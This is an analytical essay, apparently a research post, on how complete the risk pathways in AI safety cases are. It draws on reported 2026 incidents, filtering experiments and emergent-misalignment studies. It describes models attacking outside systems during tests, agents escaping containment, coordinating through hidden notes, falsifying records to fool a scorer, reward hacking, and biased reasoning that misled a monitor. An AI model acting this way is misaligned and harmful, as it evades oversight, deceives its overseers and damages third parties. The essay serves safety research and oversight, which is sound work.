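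These incidents affected the argument's claims about how the models behave, which apply to every pathway, but did not add a pathway to the list. That is a sensible response, but the threat model mainly concerns an AI system that uses its access within an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions. In these incidents, the models broke into other people's systems. Such a break-in is not one of the eight pathways, though it could be a step in some of them, such as self-exfiltration. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, so they do not refute Claim 7, but they are a good reason to review the list.

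### What METR could check in 2026

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes and kept their conclusions. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) says that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

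Someone who works only from a developer's document can find contradictions, weak evidence and overconfident wording, but is worst placed to find what the document omits. In 2025, the problem with the written reasoning came to light because METR could question employees and ask for data.

METR has also judged the risk separately from the argument that it is low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from AI systems automating research was very low. A reviewer who agrees that a risk is low may be relying on other evidence, such as experience with earlier models. That agreement should reassure people about the current models, but it does not strengthen a claim that the list of pathways is complete, which the developer hopes to reuse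 for the next model.

### Other ways to organise the list

Anthropic's eight pathways are separate scenarios. Goemans and colleagues' 2024 cyber template has more structure because it combines attackers, methods and targets. Four kinds of attacker, five methods and six kinds of target give 120 combinations, and a developer can go through them and record why it set any aside. A reviewer can then question a particular exclusion. The list may still be incomplete, since a sixth method would add 24 combinations that nobody has considered, but a reviewer can check separately for missing attackers, methods and targets instead of asking only whether anything is missing.

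The template's category of "novel" attacks is a remainder, like U. But the template's claim is that the developer could respond to such attacks in time, while Claim 7 is an estimate that the remainder is small. A response plan is easier to test, for example in a drill, but it does little against irreversible harm.

OpenAI published guidelines for its own safety cases in September 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

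The guidelines are grouped by what the developer does (technical safeguards, operational guidelines, and investigations of misalignment incidents), whereas Anthropic's arrangement is based on what could go wrong. Safeguards that work against many kinds of failure, such as fuel-tank inerting, are especially valuable when the list of pathways may be incomplete. But a developer can follow every recommended practice and still not know which harms those practices fail to prevent. Someone has to list the pathways, if only to decide whether the safeguards are in the right places. The investigations could help with that if people use what they learn to change the list as well as the safeguard that failed.

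### Whether a safety case needs a complete list

A safety engineer might object that requiring a complete list of pathways asks too much. Regulators approve aircraft and reactors even though nobody has listed every way they could fail, and a system can be acceptably safe despite some risk from unforeseen causes. Developers could never finish such a list, and they might waste effort on far-fetched pathways instead of studying the likely ones.

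The objection is right about exhaustive lists, but a developer still needs to make a claim about the unlisted pathways. To conclude that the total risk is acceptable, a developer must believe that L + U + E is below some limit, which requires believing something about U. "The unlisted pathways together add little" is a much weaker claim than "there are no unlisted pathways", but it is still a factual claim that needs evidence. A developer without that evidence can truthfully say that the listed risks are low, but should not claim that the total risk is acceptable.

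Unlike AI developers, aircraft engineers can also compare the failures they predicted with hundreds of millions of flight hours, and they use designs that change slowly. Even so, the fuel tank reviews showed that their lists were incomplete. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss-of-control risk is nascent, and that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about it that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Claim 7 is at least a separate, numbered claim, but "sufficient" has no agreed meaning, so it is unclear what discovery would show the claim to be false. One improvement would be to specify such a discovery in advance, for example that an outside team finds a pathway that Anthropic's own staff rate as at least as risky as the riskiest of the eight.

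### Comparing independent lists

The easiest way to test a list is to have other people write their own before they see it. A reviewer who first reads eight well-argued pathways is in a similar position to the students and mechanics who saw a pruned fault tree. METR's 2025 review began when Anthropic sent it a draft, and the 2026 review of the misalignment section used only the report. The DeepMind reviewers, by contrast, drew up their own routes to harm.

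Two independent lists can also be used to estimate how many pathways both teams missed, by the mark-recapture method. Suppose the developer lists eight pathways and the outsiders list ten, with six in common. The outsiders found six of the developer's eight, or 75%. If they found 75% of all pathways, there are about 13 in total. The two lists together contain 12, so perhaps one is missing. If only four are in common, the same calculation gives 20 pathways, six of which are on neither list.

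The estimate will usually be too low, because people who have read the same papers think of the same pathways and overlook the same ones. Choosing outsiders with different backgrounds, such as fraud investigators or people who have studied espionage, would help. Both teams also need to divide pathways at the same level of detail, or the overlap will depend on how someone matches the two lists.

A developer could also use the old lists as a test, by giving people who have not read the reports eight of the nine pathways from 2025 and seeing whether they name the ninth. Repeating this with other pathways left out and with other teams would show roughly how often such a search finds a missing pathway.

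### Working through the control structure

Brainstorming depends on what comes to mind. Systematic hazard analysis replaces part of it with a procedure. A well-known method is STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, developed with colleagues. It has four steps:

1. Decide which losses are unacceptable and which states of the system could lead to them.
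2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system, by which actions, and with what feedback.
3. For each control action, ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, to take it, to take it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. For each dangerous case, look for the circumstances that could bring it about.

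Suppose the head of a safety team decides which experiment to run next after reading summaries written by an AI model. The choice of experiment is the control action, and the summaries are the feedback. The head might fail to choose a vital experiment, choose a useless one, choose the right one too late, or abandon a promising line of work too soon. A model that slanted its summaries could cause any of these. An analyst who asked the questions in step 3 would therefore have found that a model could steer safety research as well as spoil it, a danger that METR had to point out to Anthropic.

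The method also lets a reviewer see what the analysts did. With 50 control actions and four questions about each, there are 200 answers to check, and a blank is easy to spot. But the argument still depends on the diagram being complete, because nobody will ask about a controller that is missing from it. An analyst working from a diagram of Anthropic's own offices would not be led to consider sabotage within a government. Listing the people and systems that use a model is probably easier than listing everything that could go wrong, and another team can check the diagram against records of who has access.

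### Using incidents to check the list

In its 2025 review, METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and to share them with reviewers, so that statements about finding no concerning incidents would be more convincing. Events the following summer supported this advice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which a model might have had internet access, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026.

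This incident had therefore already happened, unnoticed, when Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in February. A lack of recorded incidents is evidence about a pathway only if someone would have recorded any that occurred.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

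Finding all four incidents again is a useful check on the search. If the search had a 50% chance of catching each incident, independently, it would have found all four only 6% of the time. With an 80% chance, it would have found all four 41% of the time, so the result does not show that the search was nearly perfect. The check is weaker evidence about other kinds of incident, because all four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, with the same kind of mistake in the set-up, and Anthropic designed the wider search after it knew about them.

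The first scan also limits which pathways the search can detect. A model can hold back effort on safety research, the first pathway on Anthropic's list, without using the internet, so a transcript of it doing so might never reach the second stage. For the same reason, four incidents of a single type are far too few for a Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next one will be of a new type. To test a list of pathways with incident data, a developer needs to collect incidents independently of the list, for instance by letting any employee report anything strange, and only then try to assign each one to a pathway. Incidents that fit none of the pathways are valuable because they show that the list is incomplete.

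### Conditions that reopen the case

The tests a list has passed apply only to the system as it was at the time. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE, which limits how old a list can get. But the risk can change between reports, because a company can give a model a new tool the day after publication. A safety case should therefore name the events that reopen it: an incident that fits no listed pathway, a new kind of access, a reviewer's discovery of another pathway, or the failure of a general claim on which several pathways depend. It should also name the person who has to act when one of these events occurs.

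Such a condition is useful only if people can tell whether it has been met. In its August report, Anthropic also considered the risk that AI systems will automate AI research. It suggested that this might begin to be a problem when progress was twice as fast as before AI began to speed it up. It judged that progress had not yet reached that pace, though with less confidence than before. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It published this view on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the report covers.

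## AI experiments and incidents in which another route remained open

A researcher can look for an overlooked pathway by removing one cause of a harm from a model and then trying to produce the harm another way. Such experiments give fairly clear evidence because the experimenter knows which cause is missing. After the AI incidents of 2026, investigators had to work out which causes had been absent.

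### Filtered models under attack

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the text. For the most heavily filtered model, a program discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training.

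The researchers measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, with multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. A model can beat chance on these questions without knowing the biology, since always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% and random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

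Next, they trained the models further on 24,453 documents about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text also weakened the added safeguards, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. So filtering did close one route by itself, because fine-tuning on unrelated text did not accidentally restore the knowledge.

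A determined attacker could train the model further. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could cheaply run thousands more. They expect good documents to be harder to get than computing time. The collection they used and its companion datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

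To test the other route, the researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. A specialist was supposed to know each answer from memory, while a layperson would need the abstract but could then answer easily. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, so the route is open. But the test only required them to find a fact in a paragraph, which is much easier than correcting a novice's mistakes in a laboratory, so it is poor evidence of how much harm could come through that route.

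O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, a form of extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text. It made the models much worse at using the abstracts, so it addressed the weakness that filtering left.

| Safeguard | Attacker supplies a text | Attacker fine-tunes the model | Attacker does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Failed | Largely held | Failed |
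| Circuit breaking | Largely held | Failed | Failed |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Largely held | Largely held | Failed |

The bottom row is the most instructive because a tester who tried the two attacks separately would have found both routes closed and might have concluded there were no others. The combination probably worked because fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking, so the model could read the text again. The model didn't have to learn much biology from either attack.

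The researchers also tried to strengthen the filtering by adding documents containing false biology to the training data, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn later. Training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that the documents gave the models enough exposure to the subject to improve their guesses on the test.

The models were small and had no conversational training, and the researchers note that other attacks might work better than theirs. So although the experiment can show that a route is open, it can't show that filtering would work equally well in a much larger model.

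### What it costs to reopen a route

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a later paper on removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, finds that a developer could restore the missing content fairly efficiently by fine-tuning, without starting again from scratch. It suggests that this would probably still be quite expensive for an adversary. That expense is useful protection against someone with little money, but much less useful against a government or a large company.

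The filter can also miss documents. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), accurate labels are hard to get for a collection as large as a modern training set. Filtering is therefore usually evidence that a model saw less dangerous text, not that it saw none. As an alternative, the paper studies steering the dangerous knowledge into a chosen part of the model during training and then deleting that part.

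Measuring how hard it is to restore an ability lost to data filtering requires an unfiltered model for comparison. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left certain viral genomes out of its training data, and other researchers improved some of its dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on them. But as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering, so the fine-tuning might have restored most of what was lost or only a little. That study instead trains protein models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering and measures how much computing it takes to recover the lost ability. A safety case could use such a figure directly, because an estimate of the computing needed to reopen a route is better supported than a claim that the route is closed.

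### Misbehaviour that nobody trained for

Filtering seems to work much better on facts than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text still produced it under some attacks, and that filtering out harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, whereas being abusive or complying with a harmful request takes no special knowledge. If so, a developer cannot conclude that a model won't act maliciously just from the absence of examples of malicious behaviour in its training data.

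In a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, language models became broadly misaligned after narrow training, without being instructed to be malicious in general. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the researchers fine-tuned the models on answers that contained code with security flaws. The models then began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

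Two comparisons in the same experiment help identify the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce broad misalignment, and neither did fine-tuning on flawed code with a prompt that presented it as educational. Flawed code was therefore not sufficient by itself, and the apparent reason for writing it mattered. One possible explanation is that a model learns what kind of assistant would slip a flaw into someone's program without telling them, and then behaves like that assistant elsewhere.

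In November 2025, Anthropic reported broad misalignment in models that had learned reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task without doing what the task was meant to teach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) summarises an August 2026 follow-up, in which Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments where reward hacking was possible. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave to the same degree in the simulated cyberattacks, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

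The experiment used a higher concentration of cheatable environments than Anthropic's normal training. Anthropic chose the 80 environments because they were cheatable, while a review in April had flagged just over 10% of the environments in its normal training mix, some of them for problems unrelated to cheating. The result shows that cheating can be enough to cause serious misalignment, but not how much cheating a model can learn before that happens.

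Anthropic states that it does not believe cheating is the only cause of alignment problems, or even of the incidents it disclosed that summer. A model whose training rewards no cheating may therefore still be poorly aligned.

### Tests with an open internet connection

In all four incidents, the prompts for the hacking tests said that the Claude models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given them a live connection. There were seven runs in total, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

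The reasoning behind this kind of test is valid, because any attack on an outside system requires a connection, just as a fuel tank explosion requires flammable vapour. The argument failed here because there was a connection. Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that none of the models had deliberately tried to escape and that it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Someone who thought of a dangerous AI system as one that escapes and follows its own plans could have checked for both, found neither, and concluded that the tests were safe. But the models reached real systems through a route that was still open, while pursuing the goal they had been given.

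Anthropic at first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On that view, closing the connection would fix the problem. In September, after a longer investigation, it revised this judgement. It still believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it had also found two problems in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could do harm.

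A case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August supports the revision. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so the set-up contained no mistake, but the model still took unauthorised actions online. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the institute found no escape and no resulting real-world harm.

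### Four models, several reasons

The models in Anthropic's four incidents did similar things while giving different accounts of their targets.

| Model | How its written reasoning mostly described the targets | What stopped it when researchers replayed the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | An unmistakable statement that the system was on the public internet |
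| Internal research model | Parts of a simulated copy of the internet | Permission to abandon the task, or a firm statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | A note from the operator forbidding access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Not tested |

Convincing a model that its target is real closes only one route to harm. Opus 4.7 acted against its target without mistaking the real internet for a simulation, though a developer who had looked only at Mythos 5 might have decided that this mistake was the danger. When researchers paused Opus 4.7's run and asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to be there. Adding a record that showed the business was years old barely changed how often it acted against the target, from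 69% of replays to 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero.

Even for Mythos 5, the mistaken belief may have been more of an excuse than a cause. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run by itself, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. In another test, researchers replayed the run with stronger evidence that the target was real, added just before the model committed to publishing malicious software. The share of replays in which it said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. An unmistakable statement that the target was real stopped it from publishing by the original route, though in 22%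 of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The July account described it as somewhat reassuring that the internal research model stopped on its own once it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time, which shows the risk of reading too much into a single good outcome. When its instructions allowed it to abandon a broken task without penalty, the same model always gave up within four turns of losing its original target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but the command to do so did not work.

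Anthropic did not find a single root cause in Mythos 5's training, but it considers one decision a mistake. It had left out some environments that teach a model to accept failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. In a later comparison, a version trained with more of these environments showed less biased reasoning, though the problem remained. Its median score was 2, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

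The biased reasoning that excused Mythos 5's behaviour also misled one of the monitors. When Anthropic ran a system that reviews transcripts after the event, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Without the model's written claims that everything was simulated, it flagged about half. Other monitors, which Anthropic built after the incidents to block attempts to leave a test environment, caught the behaviour reliably.

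The incidents resemble the test-environment scenario that DeepMind's outside reviewers had published in April. An ordinary error created the opportunity, and the models did not need to be good at concealment to use it. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide its actions. The Claude models attacked outsiders while still trying to finish the exercise and, unlike the agent in the scenario, did not try to escape the company's oversight.

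Situational awareness also played almost the opposite role here from its role in DeepMind's argument, where a harmful model needs it. These models would have been safer if they had better understood where they were and whom they had permission to attack. But the incidents do not refute DeepMind's safety case, which was about severe harm from a different and less capable model. Even the worst incident was far from a catastrophe. By Anthropic's account, the damage was access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data.

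### A repaired flaw and a second one

Anthropic had started looking for such incidents because of what happened at OpenAI in July. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. The AI agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to be unable to communicate with one another, but they could download software from a shared internal service.

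OpenAI traces the trouble to May, when agents in training began leaving each other notes in that service. In late June, agents exploited a flaw in it to gain administrator access. Staff investigated after a security alert on 27 June, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop. After the service crashed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaw, withdrew the agents' shared password and limited the requests they could make. It resumed the tests on 7 July.

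The known cause of the earlier break-in was gone, but the next day agents used a separate, previously unknown flaw to get around the controls and reach the internet. They also found a new way to leave notes in the same service. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

Resuming the tests made sense only if those who decided to do so thought the repairs were sufficient or the remaining risk was acceptable. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not realised how significant the notes were. They had dealt with a software flaw, but the agents still had a reason to look for another one. OpenAI also reports that the agents that restarted the exchange of notes had been trained while notes and internet access were available. If that training taught them to look for such openings, closing the first one would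 not have removed the habit.

Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) similarly concluded that as agents become more capable, better security controls alone will not prevent such incidents. OpenAI's plan covers monitoring, alignment and incident response as well as security.

### Agents that already had the answers

The obvious motive for the attack was to steal the test answers. OpenAI's account tends to support this explanation, since it describes agents inferring that Hugging Face might hold models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. A developer who accepted this explanation might expect to prevent another attack by keeping answer keys off any system that agents might be able to reach.

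METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) suggests this would not have been enough. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its answers, so they could produce the correct one for any of their tasks. They still attacked Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the answers they already had would have passed.

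Many of these agents also had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly because of errors the benchmark's makers had not noticed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) also lists less common motives, such as finding solutions to particular tasks and getting credentials or computing resources that the group could share. Removing any one of these motives would have left the others.

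About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR found that together they reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the rest. A test could have correctly shown that no single agent could reach those milestones without revealing that the group could.

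In the other example, agents deliberately inserted false records of their actions into at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt adds that they seldom seemed to want to deceive people. But a false record meant for the scorer can also mislead a human investigator, so the records could be untrustworthy even if no agent wanted to deceive people. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones.

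These findings about motive are less certain than the sequence of events. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe these readers as often unreliable. They inferred motives from what the agents under investigation wrote, and Anthropic's revised assessment shows how misleading that can be. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The fact that the agents under investigation already had the answers is firmer evidence, because it does not depend on trusting their explanations.

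### Clean results in one simulation

Anthropic later tested its models in three simulations based on both companies' incidents. The first was a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. The second was a set of programming and similar tasks that a model could not finish without testing or crossing the boundary of its environment. The third was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face.

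| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to cross the boundary | Attack on the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in a third of its runs in one simulation, but had a clean record in the other two. All four models look safe if judged by the last column alone. A zero in one scenario was a poor guide to the others, even though the same company had designed all three from similar events.

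In the third simulation, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of its runs, while none of the eight ordinary models tested did. The absence of that training seems to have been enough to prevent this attack under these conditions, but it did not prevent the harmful actions in the first column.

The percentages do not estimate how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the tasks were impossible by design. In every run of the hacking exercise where a model did severe harm, it had expressed the correct belief that its surroundings were fake in some way. A model that behaves badly in a simulation it has recognised might behave better elsewhere, although Mythos 5 had expressed the same belief while on the real internet.

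Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. Anthropic has since added one and expects that other gaps remain.
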